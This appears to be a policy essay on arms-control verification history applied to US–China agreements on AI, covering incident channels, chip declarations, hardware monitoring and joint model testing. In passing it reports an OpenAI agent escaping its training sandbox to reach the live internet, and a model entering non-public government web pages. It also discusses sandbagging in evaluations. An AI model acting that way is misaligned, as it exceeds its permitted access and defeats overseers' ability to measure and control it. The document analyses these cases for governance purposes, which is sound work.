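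In 1973 American intelligence noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If they were for missiles, they broke the 1972 freeze on launchers. The Soviet delegation said the silos were protected control posts for launching missiles from other silos. According to a 1978 State Department compliance report, the Americans kept asking questions and collecting intelligence until they were satisfied that this was true, and closed the matter in early 1977.

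The Soviet side had complaints too, including one about shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction, which blocked Soviet satellites' view of the silos. The United States said the shelters protected against the weather, but in 1977 it cut their size by almost half. Because the talks were private, it could do this without seeming to admit a violation.

The silo question took nearly four years to settle. A government worried about a secret AI project might have only months, although it could ask for an immediate visit, which the 1972 agreements did not provide for.

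### When the suspicion was right

Some critics think officials are too slow to accuse a rival of violations. Dodge (2026) argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* that the United States observes even the "spirit" of its agreements while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. In the foreword, Keith Payne writes that Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Their publisher, the National Institute for Public Policy, has long been sceptical of arms control, but the danger is real, because officials who have staked their reputations on an agreement have a reason to accept weak excuses.

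Dodge's best example is a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American intelligence discovered in 1983. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new radars for early warning of missile attack only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. This one was far inland and faced across Siberia. Soviet officials told the Commission that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. They repeated this claim for years, and in 1987 let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished building. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it.

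The case supports the complaint only in part. The Reagan administration publicly called the radar an almost certain violation in January 1984, within months of its discovery. It did not leave the treaty, but it refused to drop the issue, and the radar never went into operation. The administration also suggested, wrongly, that the radar might be part of a forbidden nationwide missile defence. Later Soviet accounts indicate that it was meant for early warning and that planners chose the site because building in the far north would have cost more.

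The 1984 report contained both the accusation about the Soviet radar, which was correct, and the charge about 150-kiloton tests, which was wrong. Believing or dismissing all such accusations would therefore have led to a mistake.

### Why some disputes ended and others did not

Evidence was most useful when it bore directly on the charge and the accused could not control it. Foreign seismic stations located the Kara Sea tremor, and American scientists measured the Soviet test with their own cable. The dispute in Iraq was over what had happened to bombs made in the 1980s, which no instrument could measure. An empty warehouse could mean that the bombs had been destroyed or just moved.

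Governments could back down more easily when a dispute was private, but they still needed evidence to settle it. The public accusation over the Kara Sea was hard to withdraw even after the specialists had changed their minds. Carter's private protest about Soviet tests achieved nothing, because neither government had given the other the data that would have shown who was right.

Settling a dispute also took political will. American scientists had shown by the early 1970s that geology distorted estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, but the US government took more than a decade to change its method. The Soviet Union admitted that its Krasnoyarsk radar violated the ABM Treaty only after Mikhail Gorbachev had made better relations with the West a priority.

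Whether restraint survived while a dispute was unresolved depended partly on what each side feared losing. Evernden and Marsh thought the Soviet Union would gain no technical advantage from testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. Defense officials worried more about tests of 300 kilotons or above, but both countries had tested larger weapons before the limit began, and the United States could safely keep observing the limit while the argument continued. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders were much less willing to wait for an answer about Iraq. Officials who suspected a secret AI project could be similarly unwilling to wait if they thought it might bring a decisive advantage, especially if the developer had deleted the records that could disprove the suspicion.

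## Transparency that reassures and verification that checks compliance

In the 1980s American officials worried both that the Soviet Union might be preparing to attack and that it might be breaking its treaties. Evidence that eased one worry was often irrelevant to the other. Reassurance transparency is openness meant to show that a country's capabilities or intentions are less threatening than others fear. Compliance verification is the use of agreed methods to check whether a party is keeping to a specific limit.

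Inviting foreign officers to watch tank exercises may calm fears of a surprise attack, but the officers will not learn how many missiles the host government has hidden. Neighbours may still fear a government that passes every missile inspection, because the number of missiles it is allowed may be enough to destroy them.

Reassurance raises a wary government's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Verification can do this too, but it also reduces the harm if the estimate is wrong, because the government discovers cheating sooner. Verification therefore lowers the trust threshold, as does better security at AI laboratories.

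### What each instrument discloses

In Stockholm in 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to give at least 42 days' notice of any military exercise in Europe with 13,000 troops or more, and to invite observers if there were at least 17,000. The Vienna Document, which replaced the Stockholm agreement in 1990, added a yearly exchange of information about armed forces. Later versions lowered the thresholds to 9,000 troops for notice and 13,000 for observers. Preparations for an attack are easier to notice when armies announce their routine exercises.

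The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, let its members photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and New START, in force from 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each.

| Instrument | What a state discloses | Who chooses what others see | How a state could mislead |
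|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of exercises | Size, place and dates | The host | Split one big exercise into several small ones |
| Observers at exercises | Troops in the field | Mostly the host | Stage a harmless display |
| Open Skies flights | Photographs of its territory | The visitor, who plans the route | Hide or move equipment during the 72 hours' notice |
| INF | Numbers and locations of missiles and launchers | The host declares sites, and the visitor picks which to inspect | Keep missiles at an undeclared site |
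| New START | Numbers and locations of missiles, bombers and launchers, and warheads per missile | The host declares, and the visitor picks the base and the missile | Load extra warheads after the inspectors leave |

The first three instruments mainly reassure, and the treaties' inspections verify compliance. But the Stockholm agreement did some of both, because it also let countries send inspectors at short notice to check whether an exercise was as large as announced, and the host could not refuse them.

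Reassurance is easy to manipulate because the host chooses what to disclose. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just below the number that would have obliged them to invite observers, and Western officials believed that far more took part. A refusal to reassure can still be a useful warning. In February 2022 Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain its troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks.

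Under New START, inspectors at a missile base picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the host could cover to hide their design. If ten of a base's 50 missiles carried an extra warhead, inspectors who picked at random would have a 20% chance of finding a violation on one visit and a 67% chance over five. They would never find a violation if the host picked the missile, because it could always choose a compliant one.

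Inspectors also need continued access. The INF inspections ended in 2001, after both sides had destroyed their declared missiles. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

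### How much monitoring a state can safely accept

Rivals could remove almost any doubt about compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why with a model of two states, one of which could secretly build a weapon. In a deal, that state gives up the weapon in exchange for a better settlement of the two states' other disputes.

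The deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. Let λ be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ the chance that monitoring catches a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k the programme's cost. S is the most that the deal can add to what the state would get without one, and G is what the weapon is worth compared with being punished. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating does not pay if:

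(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. A cheat loses the benefits of the deal if the other party catches it, and also if it succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known. If S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, monitoring must catch 16% of secret programmes when λ is 5%, 44% when λ is 10%, and 76% when λ is 15%.

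The security requirement limits how much monitoring the inspected state can accept. Inspectors may learn which buildings to bomb or which officers to recruit. The state cannot safely let them in if they would learn enough to make their government prefer attacking to keeping the deal. If the state could accept only monitoring that catches at most 60% of secret programmes, a deal would be possible when λ is 5% or 10%, but not when it is 15%.

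A higher λ also tends to lower the upper limit. A state that could expel the inspectors and arm quickly must get more from the deal to stay in it, which leaves less to dissuade the other side from attacking. If secret AI projects could succeed quickly, an AI agreement would need more intrusive monitoring, but the parties could safely accept less of it.

In this model, even states with hostile aims could always reach a deal if inspectors learned only whether the other side was cheating. The obstacle is therefore the other information inspectors learn.

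### Evidence for the trade-off

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship, which took years and usually happened in the open. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because its military stocks had fallen dangerously low. In 1933 the head of the Admiralty warned that inspectors would expose the "bareness of the cupboard". If they had, France might have stopped believing Britain's promise to help defend it.

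The INF Treaty negotiations show how changing the proposed inspections can make a deal possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might study stealth technology. In the second round of talks they proposed continuous monitoring of a single production plant. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

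Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their military opposed inspections more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect its strength. Governments can evidently overestimate the danger of being inspected, as they can overestimate a rival's weapons.

Weapons inspections in Iraq posed a real danger to Saddam Hussein. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also protected him, and the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Drawing on Gregory Koblentz's research, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors to protect himself, and they reject the usual explanation that he wanted to keep Iran guessing about his weapons. Senior American officials took his obstruction as proof that he had something to hide.

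Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without this trade-off there would have been no war in 2003, which is doubtful given the other American motives. They also point out that their three cases involved almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, which shows the cases mattered but not how much of the arming the trade-off caused. In the Soviet case, Gorbachev's wish for better relations may explain both the milder view of inspections and the treaty.

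Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring never gives a false alarm. They expect a modest rate of false alarms to make deals harder without changing their main result. The model also assumes that states have already disclosed anything they would gain by disclosing, which is a more serious limitation for reassurance. Iraq would have gained by showing that it had no weapons of mass destruction, but its own statements had little credibility and it feared the inspectors who could have confirmed them.

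### When rivals choose light or intensive monitoring

How much monitoring a government wants also depends on what it already thinks of its rival. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that after political upheaval in a rival country, states that used to trust each other hedge against the uncertainty with a lightly monitored agreement, such as one based on self-reporting, while states that expected deceit insist on intensive monitoring.

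Suppose a government gains 10 if its rival complies, loses 20 if the rival cheats undetected, and gets 0 if it catches the rival cheating or makes no arrangement. Light monitoring reduces its payoff by 0.3 and catches half of cheating, while intensive monitoring reduces its payoff by 2.5 and catches 90%.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Informal understanding | Light monitoring | Intensive monitoring | Best choice |
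|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 | 9.3 | 7.3 | Informal understanding |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | Light monitoring |
| 60% | −8.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 | Intensive monitoring |
| 90% | −17.0 | −8.3 | −3.3 | No arrangement |

A government whose estimate rises from 2% to 25% will want a light agreement, and one whose estimate falls from 90% to 60% will want an intensive one. Vaynman uses the INF Treaty to show how such doubt can lead to intensive monitoring. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued in a meeting with him over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and the first unresolved issue on their list was how to verify the treaty. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity and the Iran–Contra scandal.

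Vaynman's claim is about the average effect of political upheaval. Upheaval can also destroy agreements, as it did when political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the interwar naval treaties. The United States and China are closer to the distrustful states in Vaynman's account, so a lightly monitored agreement to slow AI would probably satisfy neither. They would need intensive monitoring, which carries the greatest risk of exposing secrets.

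### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the company's filters and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the gap was closed and tested the system further. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September.

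Rivals therefore learned what OpenAI had stopped, why, and when it meant to restart. But OpenAI chose what to disclose, decided which models counted as its most capable, and would itself judge when the conditions for restarting were met. The table shows the evidence an outside auditor could have used to check the announcement.

| What OpenAI announced | Evidence that could confirm it | What could still mislead an auditor |
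|---|---|---|
| It stopped the affected run | Job records and dated copies of the model | A restart from a saved copy under another name |
| It paused other frontier training | A full list of its chip clusters, with power and network records from before and during the pause | Clusters missing from the list, or training disguised as ordinary use |
| It paused evaluation and tool use | Logs of every request to the models | A strong model left out of the "most capable" group |
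| It would restart only after fixing the gap | Results of the security tests | A weak standard chosen by OpenAI |

A rival could not have confirmed OpenAI's pause in frontier model training by checking whether the company's data centres were busy. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for outside developers kept running during the pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

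Even the dates of the pause were hard to follow from outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, says it lasted from 20 September to 1 October. But KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the company's announcement of the restart on 23 October. A rival that relied on such reports could have thought OpenAI was still paused three weeks after it had restarted.

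The pause also gave only limited reassurance. It lasted 11 days, a small part of an American lead of several months. A company determined to dominate could have accepted the same delay, so the pause was weak evidence that OpenAI was not seeking dominance. It was better evidence that OpenAI feared losing control of its models, which might help a rival judge how reluctant American developers are to race. The Beijing newspaper treated the pause as a sign of real danger from AI agents and did not suggest that it was a trick.

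But a company cannot speak for its government. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and would keep its lead over China. A Chinese official who fully believed OpenAI would still have had to consider what the US government and other American companies might do.

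The transparency–security trade-off applied here too. To confirm the pause, auditors would have had to examine the network whose weakness had just let an agent out. Auditors working for a rival could have used what they learned to break in. OpenAI had reason to fix the weakness before letting anyone examine the network, but by then much of the pause would have been over.

After an earlier pause, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed. It has also asked governments to "facilitate monitoring and coordination" for a slower pace, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Neither statement gave rivals a way to check the September pause.

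### When openness alarms a rival or helps it catch up

Openness reassures a rival only if the truth is less alarming than what the rival believes. Honest Soviet figures would have calmed American fears of a missile gap. In August 2026 OpenAI said its earlier pause was partly due to preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack ability. A reader worried about accidents might have been glad that the company had slowed down, but a Chinese official worried about American hacking would have learned that a much more capable tool was on the way.

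States may have good military reasons to hide their strength. Coe and Vaynman cite work by Branislav Slantchev and David Lindsey, who found that a state may hide its strength even at the risk of war, because an opponent that knew of it would prepare countermeasures. But secrecy can also work against the state, since a worst-case planner may imagine something stronger than what is hidden. In the race models discussed earlier, however, full knowledge can lead both rivals to take less care if they are nearly level.

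The danger of helping a rival catch up is greater in AI than it was with missiles. A Soviet inspector could not build a missile just from learning that it was of a permitted type, but an inspector who reads a company's training code might learn a method that works in any large data centre. Even safety information can be useful to a competitor. OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring system uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A rival could use that figure to plan a similar system, or to work out how much computing power it would save by going without one.

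This objection is weaker against verification of a narrow limit than against broad reassurance. A company may have to let others study what a model can do to show that it is harmless, but accounting for its chips and their use may be enough to show that it is not training a model. The INF negotiators made a similar choice when they settled for a sensor that could identify a banned missile instead of demanding access to everything in the factory.

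A third party could protect secrets further by inspecting both sides and telling each only whether the other was complying. Both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report cheating and keep everything else confidential. The United States reportedly used United Nations inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence against Saddam, so Chinese officials would have reason to ask who employed the inspectors and who could see their notes.

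## Data exchange, joint testing and incident channels for AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other about incidents, but not to exchange figures on their chips, training runs or models. Exchanging these figures could correct some of the mistakes that lead rivals to race. American officials might learn from a count of Chinese chips that they had overrated China's computing power, though they would not learn whether Chinese leaders would keep a promise. Each exchange also requires a government to reveal something to its rival, and a government that wants to cheat will look for ways to evade it.

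### What Washington and Beijing agreed

On 20 September, in Manhattan, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials. The talks left out American export controls on chips (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations that month (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

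The Washington summit took place a few days later, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares how the two governments described the deal afterwards. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange "by November". The Chinese State Council called it an AI dialogue and put the next exchange "in November". Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents, and Wu reported that they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

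Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", so the administration is unlikely to accept an international body with power over American developers.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments still had not announced a date for the dialogue, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted. Neither government appears to have reported a separate session that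 month, or any exchange of testing methods. They may have treated the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

The main known result of that meeting is the pledge to keep humans involved in major military operations, which could ease the fear that a rival would let a machine start a war. The pledge doesn't require either side to reveal secrets, but neither can verify that the other is keeping it. An army could also technically comply by having an officer approve each of the machine's recommendations within seconds.

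Better technology may not help much in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates the prospects for such verification as "very limited" today and "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

### Why an incident channel does not measure capability

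The channel would be most useful for stopping one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. If it had entered a Chinese government system, officials in Beijing might have suspected American spies. A prompt call from Washington would have offered them an innocent explanation.

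Those receiving the call would still have had to decide whether to believe it, because a government caught spying could say the same thing. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries share no criteria for giving notice and no understanding of how to respond. They also have not announced who will staff the channel.

The number of incident alerts a rival sends is a poor measure of its progress, because it depends on how widely the rival uses its models, how good its safeguards are and how willing it is to admit failure. A careful developer with a very strong model may have fewer incidents to report than a careless one with a weak model.

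Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that the United States has a secret project far ahead of its public models. Suppose also that a reportable incident would occur in 20% of years if the project exists and in 10% if it doesn't. If Washington reported every incident, a year without an alert would lower the Chinese estimate only from 20% to 18%. If it concealed half the incidents from a secret project, alerts would come in 10% of years whether or not the project existed, so neither an alert nor its absence would change the estimate.

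An honest alert can also cause alarm by revealing that a model can do something the other side thought impossible, or that a laboratory has a security flaw. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that disclose nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could hinder even those.

### Declaring chips and data centres

A declaration of chips and large data centres could correct an estimate of a rival's computing power that is too high or too low.

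Public information already narrows the range of plausible estimates of how many AI chips China has. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming owners, which left 3.4 million with smaller or unknown owners. If China secretly held a tenth of those, it would have 30% more chips than the count suggests. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder, and Epoch AI has located facilities holding only about 15% of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

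Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a site just below that size could do the computing behind DeepSeek's R1 in about 12 days. A training run 100 times larger would take one such site more than three years, or ten of them about four months if they could work together efficiently. Satellites therefore make a huge project harder to hide at a single site, but they can't rule out one spread across smaller sites.

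Declaring where AI chips are kept would show a rival which buildings to bomb in a war. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same danger. A list of chips is also far less useful to a competitor than a model or its training code.

The easiest way to cheat is to leave some chips undeclared. Inspectors can confirm that declared chips exist much more easily than they can confirm that no others do, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres. Few companies can make the parts. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms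 produce the fast memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

If inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began. Hidden chips would also become outdated as newer ones improved, but this would offer less protection if better training methods let developers do more with old chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing power needed for dangerous AI falls.

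### Monitoring what the chips do

An official who knows where a rival's chips are may still believe that the rival is secretly training a forbidden model. Monitoring how the chips are used could correct that belief, but it brings inspectors much closer to commercial and military secrets.

Harack and colleagues describe a way to protect the secrets. A device in the data centre's network would take short digital fingerprints of the data passing between chips. Nobody can reconstruct the data from a fingerprint, but any change to the data would change the fingerprint. Later the operator would bring the full records to a neutral data centre that both countries had built and secured together. Computers there would check that the records matched the fingerprints, test whether the work had broken any rule, and release only the result.

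MIRI favours a simpler method that doesn't require inspecting the data. Inspectors would put chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users, because text takes up little space. But chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging huge updates. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending it at one megabyte a second would take more than two days, and a training run may need many thousands of updates. A cheat could find ways to exchange less data, or train a model small enough for one group.

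The three main studies broadly agree on what governments could do now, but they differ in how soon they expect the rest.

| Method | Judgement of readiness |
|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Possible at once if the host allows access (MIRI) |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Ready for use, but of unclear effectiveness (RAND) |
| Monitoring devices added outside the chips | Perhaps several months of focused work (Harack and colleagues); under two years for one design (MIRI); open to evasion until research advances (RAND) |
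| New monitoring features inside chips | Several years before enough chips have them (Harack and colleagues) |
| Full verification of rules on data-centre computing | Not possible today, but achievable with five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |

The estimates for outside devices conflict less than they seem to, because engineers might build such a device in months and then need years to convince two hostile governments that neither could tamper with it. All these periods start when governments begin serious work, so the methods get no closer to ready until then.

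The RAND paper warns that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. If monitors would catch 95% of secret training at declared sites but searches would find only 30% of undeclared sites, a sensible cheat would use an undeclared site, and the whole system would catch about 30% of cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that they focused mostly on chips already under control. Governments that follow these proposals could spend heavily on monitoring known data centres and still do almost nothing to ease their worst fear, that a rival has a hidden one.

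People who work on a secret project may be the best source on it. If each of 200 staff had an independent 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of them did would be 87%. With 20 staff, it would be 18%. A government could keep the team small and loyal, but that would slow the project. The government might also object that a foreign whistleblower programme is hard to tell apart from recruiting spies.

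### Notice of major training runs

Governments could announce large training runs in advance, as European armies announce large exercises. Advance notice could correct the belief that a surge in power use or chip purchases means a rival is breaking out of an agreement. Where no agreement exists, it could show that a rival's next model is months away.

A notice of a training run might give the start date, the approximate amount of computing and the data centre. A rival could use these facts to judge how fast it had to work to keep up, and where to aim its hackers. The announcing government could mislead by dividing a large run into several small ones, or by calling it something else. It might also honestly report that it was only extending the training of an old model, and the result could still be a large advance, as it was with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

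Advance notice of a training run offers only reassurance by itself, but other countries can check whether it was accurate. If China announced a four-month run at a named site, American analysts could see whether the site's power use rose and fell on schedule and whether a model of the expected strength appeared later. One accurate notice would prove little, but several years of them would make the next one more believable. However, a state that planned to cheat later could build up the same record.

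Most proposals go further. Five of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would require regular reports on the use of computing power, and four would have an authority approve training before it began. Kratsios's remarks suggest that the Trump administration would reject a requirement for approval by an international authority.

### Joint and parallel testing

Model tests address false estimates of the capability gap most directly. In joint testing, institutes from both countries would examine the same model together. In parallel testing, each would run agreed tests on its own country's models and exchange the results.

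Allies already cooperate on testing. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, though without Chinese participation. According to tomsmilton's personal newsletter post *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing. A rival country's institute would find it much harder to get such access.

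Joint tests of released models would teach China more than the United States, because American officials can already test many of the best Chinese models. American officials would gain most from tests of unreleased Chinese models, which Beijing has the most reason to protect. Accurate results could also show that the two countries are nearly tied, which could increase the pressure to neglect safety.

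A government could hand over a weaker model than its best for testing. It could also train a model to do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of testing. MIRI's study explains how secure hardware could deal with a simpler kind of substitution, in which the tested model is not the one in everyday use. The hardware would confirm that the code and weights were the same in both settings, but this would not show that the company had no better model.

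The same hardware can hide each side's secrets from the other. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the tester supplies encrypted questions, and the chip runs only a program that both have approved. The developer can insist that the program release only a pass or a fail, so that the tester can't use the questions to extract the model. The British institute tried this approach in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But according to the RAND paper, skilled attackers could probably break into current versions of the hardware. A foreign intelligence service would have a strong motive to try.

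The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected would be a smaller step. It could resolve disagreements caused by different measures, such as whether DeepSeek V4 trailed by two months or eight, without giving either side access to the other's models. Both sides would still have to keep some of their test questions secret. Sharing a method for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks might also help the other side learn what to aim for.

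### Shared scientific assessments

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and first published in full in January 2025, summarises research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Governments including those of the United States and China nominated experts to advise on it, so it comes close to a joint assessment, which is a technical judgement made by rivals together or by a body they both accept.

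Such a report could correct the belief that the technology is safer than it is, and it might also correct the belief that the rival is unaware of the danger. If Chinese experts publicly endorse a warning about loss of control, American officials have some reason to think that Chinese leaders have heard it, though not that they accept it. In the models of arms races, a shared danger restrains both sides only if each knows that the other sees it.

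Because such reports rely mostly on published research, they expose little and reveal almost nothing about secret projects. Governments do not need to evade them, since they can ignore them or press for milder wording. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes something much stronger, a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could order a pause. That would turn a scientific judgement into a decision about a country's AI programme, giving both governments far more reason to contest the science.

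### Outside evaluators and OpenAI's dispute over METR

Companies know more than governments about their unreleased models. Outside evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, sometimes examine these models or talk to the staff who build them. Their work could correct a false belief that a company has something far stronger than its public models or is ignoring a danger. It also brings outsiders close to the company's methods, but the company can limit what evaluators see, how long they stay and what they publish.

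A dispute at OpenAI showed why the rules for contact with outside evaluators matter. In October 2026 the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" and said they had broken policies on sensitive information. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that all three rejected this account. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the complaint concerned the manner of communicating with METR, an outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

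Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But the three researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If staff at any laboratory believe they could be fired for talking to an evaluator, they will say less, and a favourable report will be weaker evidence. A Chinese analyst would then have less reason to trust an American evaluator's findings. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would protect both staff and the company's secrets better than case-by-case judgement. Whistleblower programmes also work only if employees trust them.

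### What competitors may tell one another

American developers may also misjudge one another, for example by wrongly believing that their competitors are cutting safety work. They could correct such beliefs by exchanging information, but American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint decision to delay better products can look like such an agreement, even if its purpose is safety.

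On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Publicly supporting a policy is not obviously an agreement to follow it, and filing a lawsuit does not show that the companies broke the law. Even so, company lawyers may now advise executives to say less about when they would pause.

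Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of information. Companies can probably share a description of an accident or a method for containing a model at little legal risk. Exchanging release dates, training plans or promises to hold back carries more legal risk, but a competitor would most need this information before it slowed down. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

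Companies could reduce the legal risk by reporting to a government agency or an independent auditor instead of to each other. The auditor could announce only whether every company had kept to a safety standard. A company could still deceive the auditor, and its rivals would have to trust the finding without seeing the evidence. The legally safest way to arrange a pause would be for the government to require it, because the companies would then be obeying the law rather than making a private agreement.

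### Which measure fits which mistake

Most of these measures are useful for correcting mistakes about capabilities, accidents or present behaviour, but none reveals what a government intends to do in a few years' time.

| Measure | Mistaken belief it could correct | Easiest way to evade it | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | An accident was an attack | Stay silent, or call an attack an accident | Agreed, but with no public definition of an incident |
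| Pledge on military AI | The rival would let AI start a war | Ignore it in secret | Announced, with no means of checking |
| Declarations of chips and data centres | The rival has far more or far less computing power | Leave chips off the list | Inspections possible now; hidden chips hard to find |
| Hardware monitoring | A known data centre is secretly training a model | Use an undeclared site | Most methods need years of work |
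| Notice of training runs | Routine training is a breakout | Split or relabel the run | Possible now, but only as reassurance |
| Joint or parallel testing | A model is stronger or weaker than it is | Submit a weaker model | Methods can be exchanged now; secure tests between rivals need research |
| Shared scientific assessments | The technology is safe, or the rival has ignored the danger | Reject or dilute the findings | Already in use |
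| Outside evaluators | A company's private models are far ahead of its public ones | Restrict access or publication | In use, on terms the companies largely set |
| Exchanges between companies | Competitors are cutting safety work | Withhold or misstate plans | Legal limits unclear |
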